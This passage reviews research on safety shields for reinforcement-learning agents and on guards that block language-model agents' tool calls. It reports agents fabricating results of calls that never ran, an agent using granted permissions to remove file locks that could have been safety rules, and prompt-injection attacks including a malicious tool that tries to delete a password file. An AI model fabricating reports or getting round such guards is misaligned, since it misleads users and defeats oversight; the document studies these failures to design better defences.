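Suppose the corridor robot trains without a shield, and the designer then adds one that permanently closes cell 4. As in the earlier example, the robot gets stuck in cell 3, repeatedly proposing "forward". If it had trained with the shield, it could have learned a route around cell 4, provided one existed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites control studies that observed a similar problem, called chattering, in which a policy that doesn't account for its filter keeps triggering it and the system oscillates.

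Now suppose the robot trains behind a mask that enforces the two-step wait. The value of "forward" on arrival in cell 3 then stays at its initial 0, which is higher than the value of "stay", but this has no effect while the mask is on. If the designer removes the mask, the robot chooses "forward" and drives into the crossing traffic.

A designer who plans to add a shield after training can train the policy so that the shield rarely needs to intervene. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adds a safety term to the training objective to discourage violations, and uses the shield only at execution time. The shield infers hidden features of the environment's dynamics and accounts for uncertainty in its predictions when it blocks actions. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar dynamics, this combination led to fewer violations than other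 methods and performed competitively.

### Playing Snake with and without the shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn a safe policy while a shield protects it. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The safety rule forbids collisions with either snake.

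The snakes choose a direction only at crossings. While the agent's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates, for each exit from the next crossing, the lowest collision probability the agent could achieve over a fixed number of steps. It then masks every exit whose probability exceeds a threshold λ. If every exit exceeds λ, it leaves only the safest one unmasked.

The first agent was a simple Q-learner whose only input was the distance to the next apple. With the shield, it never lost a training game through a collision, and its reward was high from the start. It won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without the shield. It is unclear from the description whether the second agent also had the shield during these tests. Either way, an agent with this input could not learn to avoid the other snake.

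The main experiments used deep Q-learning agents that could see the map, both snakes and the apples. Könighofer and colleagues trained them for 270,000 steps without a shield, with a plain shield at λ = 0.01, or with an "informed" shield at either λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.5. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each action the shield blocks, so the agent lowers its estimate for an action that never ran. Of the two reward schemes, one favoured collecting apples and the other encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant getting dangerously close.

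Under both schemes, all the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and had the current policy play 1,000 games with no shield. In those games, the agent that had trained without a shield earned more and collided less than the shielded agents. Under the cautious scheme, the strict informed shield did reduce collisions considerably. The agents with the plain shield and the permissive informed shield did not learn to avoid collisions.

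The table shows the final results for the riskier scheme. Each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01.

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Plain shield, λ = 0.01 | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
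| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

The agent trained with the plain shield won 208 fewer games when the shield was removed. The agent trained without a shield won 43 more games when it was given one. With the shield on, chance could account for the differences between the four agents. Adding a shield after training therefore did no visible harm in this game, while removing one from an agent trained with it greatly reduced its wins. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

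The penalty for blocked actions recovered only about half of the lost reward. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent found the penalty hard to interpret because it applies to moves that could lead to a collision later, rather than to the move that causes the collision. The size of the penalty may also mislead the agent. A move with a 2% risk of collision lowers the expected reward by about 2 points if the agent plays well afterwards, but the penalty under the strict shield is 100 points, the same as for a move that is certain to cause a collision. The agent also never sees the situations that follow a blocked move, so it has no practice in escaping them if it makes such a move once the shield is off.

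### Switching off the shield in partly hidden environments

Carr and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about removing a shield. They tested five algorithms: REINFORCE, PPO, two deep versions of Q-learning, and a version of soft actor-critic with recurrent memory. The six tasks were set on grids where the agent could not see the full state, and included dodging patrols, collecting rocks and crossing the grid with limited fuel.

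Some agents received only the raw observation, which in a maze task showed only whether the current cell was a trap or an exit. Others received the belief support, the set of states the environment could be in. In the maze, a shielded REINFORCE agent that received only the observation took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task, while one that received the belief support learned it quickly.

Rewards were rare in these tasks, and the shield helped agents find them. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, an agent moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. In the maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps.

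Giving an agent information about the shield was less effective than shielding it. In the maze, Carr and colleagues found that a shielded agent with only the observation did far better than an unshielded agent with the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow.

To test the effect of removing the shield, they trained a REINFORCE agent with it for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability *p* that fell from 1 to 0. The agent kept learning after the change. The table shows the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

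| Shield | Violations during 5,000 training episodes | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the agent without a shield broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. The agent whose shield was switched off abruptly had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 of its violations fell in the remaining 4,000, a rate of 47%.

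The 27 violations under gradual withdrawal are harder to interpret, because the paper does not state how many episodes the withdrawal took. If the shield stayed on for most of training, it would have prevented most violations regardless of what the agent had learned. The five violations after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to act safely, provided the shield was fully off by then.

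The shield lowered performance in one case, the fuel task, in which a rover whose movements are uncertain has to cross a six-by-six grid. The shield makes the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so it may need several attempts to get across. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded rover risked running out and often arrived in under 13 steps. The shielded rover caught up as the episodes became longer, because it had more chances of a favourable run.

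### Why the two studies differ

Könighofer and colleagues tested each policy without letting it learn from the unshielded games, whereas Carr and colleagues kept training their agent after they switched the shield off, so it could learn from its violations. That agent committed 1,867 violations after the sudden change, which suggests, consistent with the Snake results, that it had not learned enough about danger while the shield was on.

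The unshielded agents used for comparison also performed very differently in the two studies. In Snake, the unshielded agent met apples and collisions often enough to learn from both, and it won 870 of 1,000 games. In Carr and colleagues' tasks, an unshielded agent could fail to find the goal. In one task it learned to hide in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, compared with 991 for the best policy, so a policy trained with a shield could easily do better.

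In Snake, the shield also changed which strategy worked well. Under the riskier reward scheme, all three shielded agents concentrated on cutting off the other snake and mostly ignored apples. This strategy rarely ends in a crash while the shield is on. When the shield is removed, the agent still has a dangerous strategy, and knowing which individual moves are unsafe would only partly help.

The choice of algorithm is a less likely explanation, because Carr and colleagues report that their main observations generally held for the other algorithms, and they also ran the switch-off experiment with deep Q-learning. A direct comparison would freeze their agents when the shield is switched off, or continue training the Snake agents without it, but neither study reports such a test.

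### Keeping the shield permanently

If the shield stays on, the agent doesn't need to know what a blocked action would do. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows, in the theorem that Zhang and colleagues applied, that a perfect filter, one that prevents every violation and never intervenes unnecessarily, doesn't limit the return the agent can eventually reach. The theorem also shows that if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

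The theorem also assumes that training starts in a safe state and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the filtered agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered ones. The fuel task is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem compares only safe policies and the unshielded rover did better only by breaking the safety rule.

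*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to competitive games. Two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a filter against an opponent that tries to force a failure. They then train the playing policy with that filter in place and keep it for real matches.

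Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The proof does not cover an opponent that breaks the safety rules to win. In simulation, their method won more often than eight other safe learning methods. They attribute this partly to using the same filter in training and in matches, because the policy learns to play with the filter's corrections.

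An agent whose filter is never removed may still come to need it less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy proposed how sharply a drifting car should turn. Early in training, the filter changed the proposals heavily, and episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later, the policy proposed smoother turns and the filter made few corrections. Few corrections don't make the filter safe to remove, though, because the policy may still depend on it in rare situations.

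A permanent shield needs computing time at every decision and a model of the environment that stays accurate. If the environment changes, the shield may block useful actions or allow unsafe ones.

### Withdrawal, penalties and simulated vetoes

Gradually withdrawing the shield teaches the agent about danger by letting some unsafe actions run. If the shield is active with probability 0.9, one unsafe proposal in ten gets through. This is acceptable in a simulator but causes accidents on a physical robot. Carr and colleagues recommend withdrawal for overcautious shields, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

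The method also needs a reward that penalizes violations. Otherwise the agent may learn to prefer the blocked action, as it did behind the imperfect shield in the two-step example. The agent may also depend on the safety system for its inputs. Carr and colleagues note that an agent trained with the state estimator cannot run without it unless the designer supplies a substitute, such as a fixed observation.

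Penalising vetoes avoids these accidents because the blocked action never runs. In Snake, the strict informed shield raised the average reward with the shield off from 39 to 60, still well below the 78 of the agent trained without a shield. The penalty did not lower the reward when the shield stayed on. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that a penalty does not guarantee that the agent will propose only safe actions.

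Simulated vetoes are useful for training a policy that will get a shield later. Conrad and colleagues' random overrides gave their network practice in resuming control. Random overrides can't teach a policy which of its proposals the real shield will block, because they don't depend on what it proposes. To teach that, the designer has to run the real shield, or a copy, during training. In a simulator, the designer could also alternate shielded and unshielded episodes, so the policy experiences both vetoes and the consequences of unsafe actions. Neither the Snake study nor Carr and colleagues tested this.

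Training without a shield does not make a policy safe. In Pranger and Könighofer's grid tasks, an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. Könighofer and colleagues conclude from the Snake experiments that a system that must be safe needs a shield during execution, whether or not the agent trained with one.

### Shields that change during training

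A shield can also change while the agent learns, usually because the designer doesn't know the environment well enough to build a good one at the start. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their method estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recalculates the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

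The estimated risk of an action is a range, such as a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state. If the designer accepts a 20% chance, a cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. More data narrows the range, but the agent collects no data on an action that the shield always blocks, so a cautious shield may never become less restrictive.

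Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps where it explores at random. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had found an acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of five test environments. Ignoring the shield lets some unsafe actions run during training.

The first update to the shield often lowered the agent's reward. The initial shield, which had no data, classified almost every action as unsafe and allowed only those close to the safest one. The updated shield was very different, so the agent effectively faced a new environment. The reward recovered as the policy adapted.

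The best interval between updates varied with the task. The table gives the final average reward and, in brackets, the probability that the final policy breaks the safety rule in an episode. In "antlion", an ant must get past a predator. In "sinkholes", the agent must reach goals without falling into holes, and in "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs.

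| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Updating the shield frequently worked badly in antlion, possibly because the early shields were based on too little data and committed the agent to a poor route. In the gravity task, the agent with the default update interval earned 8.27, while an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86 at a similar level of risk. A shield based on an imprecise model can therefore reduce the final return considerably, which the theorem about perfect filters does not rule out. An agent with no shield earned 30.35 in the same task but broke the safety rule in 99.2% of episodes.

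Each update to a shield also adds some risk of failure, because the new estimate may be wrong. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) limits the total probability of failure with a safety budget. The shield starts with loose bounds on the unknown quantities and blocks many actions. It tightens the bounds as evidence arrives and stops updating when the budget is used up. If the agent trains on a series of different environments, each episode has its own budget and the risks add up. For example, a budget of 0.00001 per episode allows a total failure probability of up to 0.1 over 10,000 episodes.

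A learned shield can also forget what it learned about dangerous states, because the policy visits them less often as it improves, leaving fewer examples in recent data. Zhang and colleagues train their filter alongside the policy and keep old unsafe and near-unsafe transitions in the replay buffer so that the filter continues to train on them.

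## What does a language-model agent know after a tool call is blocked?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are text that names a tool, such as a shell or a payment service, and gives its arguments. A surrounding program called the harness runs each call and adds the result to a transcript, which the model reads before writing its next step. The model's weights don't change during a task, so the transcript makes up most of the agent's internal state.

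The proposed call enters the transcript before the shield decides whether to block it. In the usual loop, which *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes, the harness appends the model's explanation and its tool calls, runs the calls one by one, and appends each output. The update-after-verdict procedure keeps a proposal out of memory until the shield has decided, so it doesn't fit this loop without changes. The harness could delete a blocked call and ask the model again, but it is simpler to leave the call in place and add a message. The agent then depends on that message to learn that the call did not run.

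In this loop the model can also write several calls in one step. For example, it might write one call to create a folder and another to save a file in it, assuming the first will succeed.

### Four replies to a blocked call

The assistant from the earlier example has a daily cap of 100 per recipient. It has sent one person 60 today and proposes to send 50 more. The table shows four ways the harness could reply. The messages are invented.

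| Reply | Text after the call | Amount sent by this call | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent no-op | an empty result | 0 | 50 was sent, if a successful transfer also returns nothing |
| Generic error | "Transfer failed" | 0 | nothing was sent, and another attempt might work |
| Explicit denial with a reason | "Not executed: daily limit 100, already sent 60" | 0 | nothing was sent, and 40 is still allowed |
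| Undisclosed substitute | "Transfer complete" | 40 | 50 was sent |

The agent would tell its user that it had sent 110, when the true total is 60 after the silent no-op and 100 after the substitute. A generic error prevents this mistake but doesn't indicate whether the agent should wait, retry or give up. Some errors also leave it unclear whether the action ran. For example, a payment can go through just before a connection drops.

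Only an explicit denial gives the agent what it needs to plan its next step. The agent can also learn from a denial, for example that a rule covers a certain file, so a designer may want to record the denial as a separate event.

### Calls that never run or run with other arguments

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) includes two measurements that resemble a silent no-op and an undisclosed substitute, although it did not study shields. Gurram tested 13 agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Because the tools were simulated, a program could recompute the correct result and check each answer against it.

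If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, his harness accepted the answer and dropped the call without telling the agent. Largely for this reason, agents reported results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These figures show that a model may fill in a call's result itself if the harness lets it continue. They don't show how an agent reacts to an empty reply, because these models had written their answers before any result could arrive.

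People reading such answers can miss the problem too. Three annotators judged a sample of runs using only a description of each task. In eight runs where the agent had executed no tool but described a plausible result, a majority of them accepted the answer as correct.

For the second measurement, Gurram changed one argument of the agent's first call after the model had written it. For example, a request for the weather in London might run as a request for the weather in Manchester. The transcript still contained "London", followed by Manchester's weather. He compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

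The substitution raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The increase was 44.7 percentage points where the altered run produced no invalid calls. The starting rate was high partly because the harness didn't give the models the tools' parameter names.

Gurram altered only the first call, so an agent could still succeed by noticing the wrong result and repeating the call. A shield would normally make the same substitution again, so repeating the call wouldn't help. But Gurram's substitutes were deliberately wrong for the task, whereas a shield's may be close to what the agent wanted. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to shields, but the cause does: the agent attributes a result to a call that did not produce it.

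When a panel of three language models graded the same pairs, the measured increase was only 2.5 points. The panel compared answers with descriptions of the tasks, so it often could not check whether a reported value was right. A designer who evaluated a substituting shield this way could miss most of the harm.

### Fabrication after a failed call

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what agents report when a tool fails openly or returns damaged data. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases, a shell and a local web server, and set up one call in each run to go wrong in one of nine ways. They sorted the final answers from 2,100 runs into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported values stated as fact) and honest failures. The table shows the results for four of the nine faults, averaged over the agents.

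| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The fault most like a veto is "permission denied", where the operating system refuses to open a file and every retry fails. Most runs ended without a false result, but in about one in seven the agent fabricated one. The runs counted as honest failures include some that gave no answer at all, so they don't prove that the agent understood what had happened.

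Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of the message by keeping the failing call the same and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. The explicit statement also led to the most correct answers, 60.5% compared with 55.6% for the empty result. With 324 runs of each kind, the differences between the explicit statement and the empty result are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between either of them and the partial data is too large.

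Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts damaged data as valid and bases its answer on it. When a call on a lasting fault visibly failed and the agent retried it three or more times, 7.0% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7% when it retried once or not at all. They conclude that agents fabricate mostly because they fail to notice the problem, rather than because repeated failures lead them to invent something.

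A short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered the fabrication rate after a permission error from about 15% to 6%. When the tool returned partial data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent can follow such an instruction only if its transcript shows that data is missing, and a silent no-op or an undisclosed substitute leaves no sign of this.

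These faults differ from vetoes. Most of them affected calls that fetch information, while a shield often blocks calls that change something, such as a payment. After a blocked payment, an agent that answered falsely would claim to have paid, and the experiments provide little evidence of how often agents make such claims. Some faults, such as timeouts, were temporary, so retrying was sensible. Every task had another legitimate way to get the answer, whereas a safety rule may forbid the goal itself.

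An agent that knows why a call failed can also use that knowledge to remove the obstacle, which would be a concern behind a shield. In the main experiment, agents could not change file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, the DeepSeek-V4 agent's success after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest agent's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. They count these successes as repairs because nobody had locked the files for safety, but the same behaviour would have bypassed the lock if it had been a safety rule.

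In another test, a second, stronger model monitored the agent and could reject its final answer. When it did, it gave instructions, and the agent could revise its answer once. Across all faults, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped less with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after a visible error, and most partial-data runs had none.

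### Notes about denied system calls

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer blocks actual security risks and then informs the agent. It checks system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. A single task triggers about 28,000 checks. A list of routine permissions and a store of earlier decisions settle almost all of them. For the remaining eight or so, a language model called the arbiter judges whether the system call is safe and needed for the task.

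A denied request fails with a permission error, but the tool that made it can continue. When the tool finishes, the harness appends a note about the arbiter's denials to the tool's output. The arbiter's decision on a request lasts for the rest of the task, so the agent can't change it by repeating the request with a better explanation.

In one attack, a tool called `validate_patch` checks a code change as advertised but also tries to delete a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion and lets the check finish. The transcript correctly shows that the tool ran. The agent never proposed the deletion, and without the note it might not learn that the tool had attempted it. Joos and Pradel intend the note to explain any errors in the output and help the agent avoid such a tool later.

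The note can also explain small changes in a result. Commands that list files often open a system file to look up the owners' names. When AgentBouncer denied access to that file, the commands usually printed numeric user IDs instead and finished normally. Without the note, an agent would see the IDs but not know why they had replaced the names.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with real software-repair tasks and delivered each attack in four ways, for 340 attacks. The attacks used instructions hidden in the task, malicious tools, and harmful scripts in the computer's files or the project's code. The table compares the agent without supervision, the agent with AgentBouncer, and a version that denies everything not on the list of routine permissions.

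| Supervision | Successful attacks | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | none |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| Deny everything not listed | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

Under AgentBouncer, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one request denied, but few of those calls failed. The blanket version blocked nearly all file writes, and agents sometimes stopped requesting tools after repeated failures. Another defence in the comparison refused whole tool calls, including 71.57% of harmless ones. It returned an error to the agent after each refusal, but the agent still solved only 1.18% of tasks because the defence blocked calls that the tasks required.

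Joos and Pradel did not test AgentBouncer without the note, so their results don't show how much the note contributed. The agent may be able to finish its tasks mainly because the blocking is precise.

### Warnings before a call runs

*StateMirror* (2026), by Shan, Huo and colleagues, tests whether telling an agent specifically what is wrong with a call helps the agent repair it. Its detector looks for calls that cannot work as intended, for instance because they name a missing file, and can stop them before they run. It does not check whether calls are safe.

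The detector first works out what a call takes for granted. If *φ(a)* is the set of conditions that call *a* requires, and *s* is the current state of the computer, it looks for the set

*H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }*

If any condition is false, the agent receives a warning that lists each false condition. For example, a script might import `DVC` from a package called `dvc`. The first condition holds because the package exists, but the second is false because the package contains nothing called `DVC`. The warning identifies the second condition, so the agent knows which part of its assumption was wrong.

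In a controlled test, Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 faulty calls with these warnings. The agents repaired 95, and 88 of the repaired calls introduced no new mismatch. During live software tasks, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

A further experiment compared blocking with ordinary error messages on 79 tasks. Both versions of each task repeated the same steps up to the faulty call. In one version the call ran and the agent had to deal with the consequences, while in the other the detector blocked the call and returned the reason.

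| Average per task | Call runs | Call blocked with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739.2 seconds | 622.7 seconds |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

With the specific warning, the agent used less time and text but did not solve more tasks. The comparison changes both the message and whether the call runs, so the reduction may not come from the message alone.

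Five of the 78 first replacements in this test did not remove the problem, and most of those five relied on the same missing software through a different command. Behind a safety shield, a similar response would be a second attempt at a forbidden action. Shan and colleagues' agents had good reason to follow the warning because it helped them pursue their goal. An agent whose goal conflicts with a safety rule may use an equally clear message to look for a way around the rule.

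A message can also be wrong. On a benchmark of 2,508 calls, 64 of the detector's 1,075 warnings were false alarms. Each would have put a false statement about the computer into the agent's transcript, where it could influence every later step.

### Why unblocked runs cannot predict the effect of blocking

How an agent responds to a blocked call affects both the agent's work and the shield's. As Ray's example of agents A and B showed, two agents can behave identically until a gate blocks a call, so unblocked runs and a judge's scores are not enough to determine how many harmless calls a safe gate must block.

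Ray also derives when a gate should block, given a model of the agent's response. Let *p* be the probability that a call breaks the rule, *w* the cost of blocking a harmless call, and λ the weight on a violation. Let Γ be the expected later cost after blocking minus the expected later cost after allowing. The gate should block when

*λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ*

With *p* = 0.2, *w* = 1 and λ = 10, the left side is 1.2. If the agent gives up after a refusal and Γ is 0, the gate should block the call. If a refusal would lead to further attempts that raise the later cost by 1.5, the rule favours allowing the same call, so the gate can't distinguish the two cases from a score for the call alone.

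The gate may also need to keep a record of its own vetoes. In another of Ray's examples, the agent makes a second proposal only if the gate blocks the first. The second proposal always receives the same score, but it breaks the rule with probability 0.6 if the first had a high risk score and 0.02 if the first had a low one. With unsafe episodes limited to 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.551 harmless calls per episode, compared with 0.863 for a gate that uses only the current score and step.

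Ray tested how blocking affects a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Text returned by the tools contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. A second model scored the risk of every proposed call, and a gate dropped those with high scores. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
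| None | 0% | 45 | 0.254 |
| 7B judge, blocks at a score of 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 0.243 |
| 3B judge, blocks at a score of 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 0.180 |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 0.264 to 0.163. The lighter gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the task groups.

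In a separate run of 389 tasks, Ray compared the outcome of each task with and without each gate. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to blocks that diverted the agent into a different attack.

The five new attacks are weak evidence that blocking caused them, because some may be due to chance. Ray used settings meant to make the models repeatable, but 45 attacks on the ungated agent succeeded on these tasks in the first experiment and 38 in the second, a difference of seven without any change to the gate. The mathematical result doesn't depend on these cases.

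In describing the experiment, Ray doesn't specify what the agent read after the gate dropped a call, so the agent's later behaviour could have been a response to an explicit refusal or to a missing result. He recommends that guardrail evaluations compare paired runs with and without the guardrail and report whether the agent can see a block.

The same caution applies when a designer changes the model or the wording of a refusal. Ray, Gurram, Kaynar and colleagues, Joos and Pradel, and Shan and colleagues all tested existing models and did not train an agent on refused calls. Such training could change how an agent continues after a block even if its behaviour without a shield stayed the same. Ray's argument implies that the designer would have to run the new agent behind the shield to find out.
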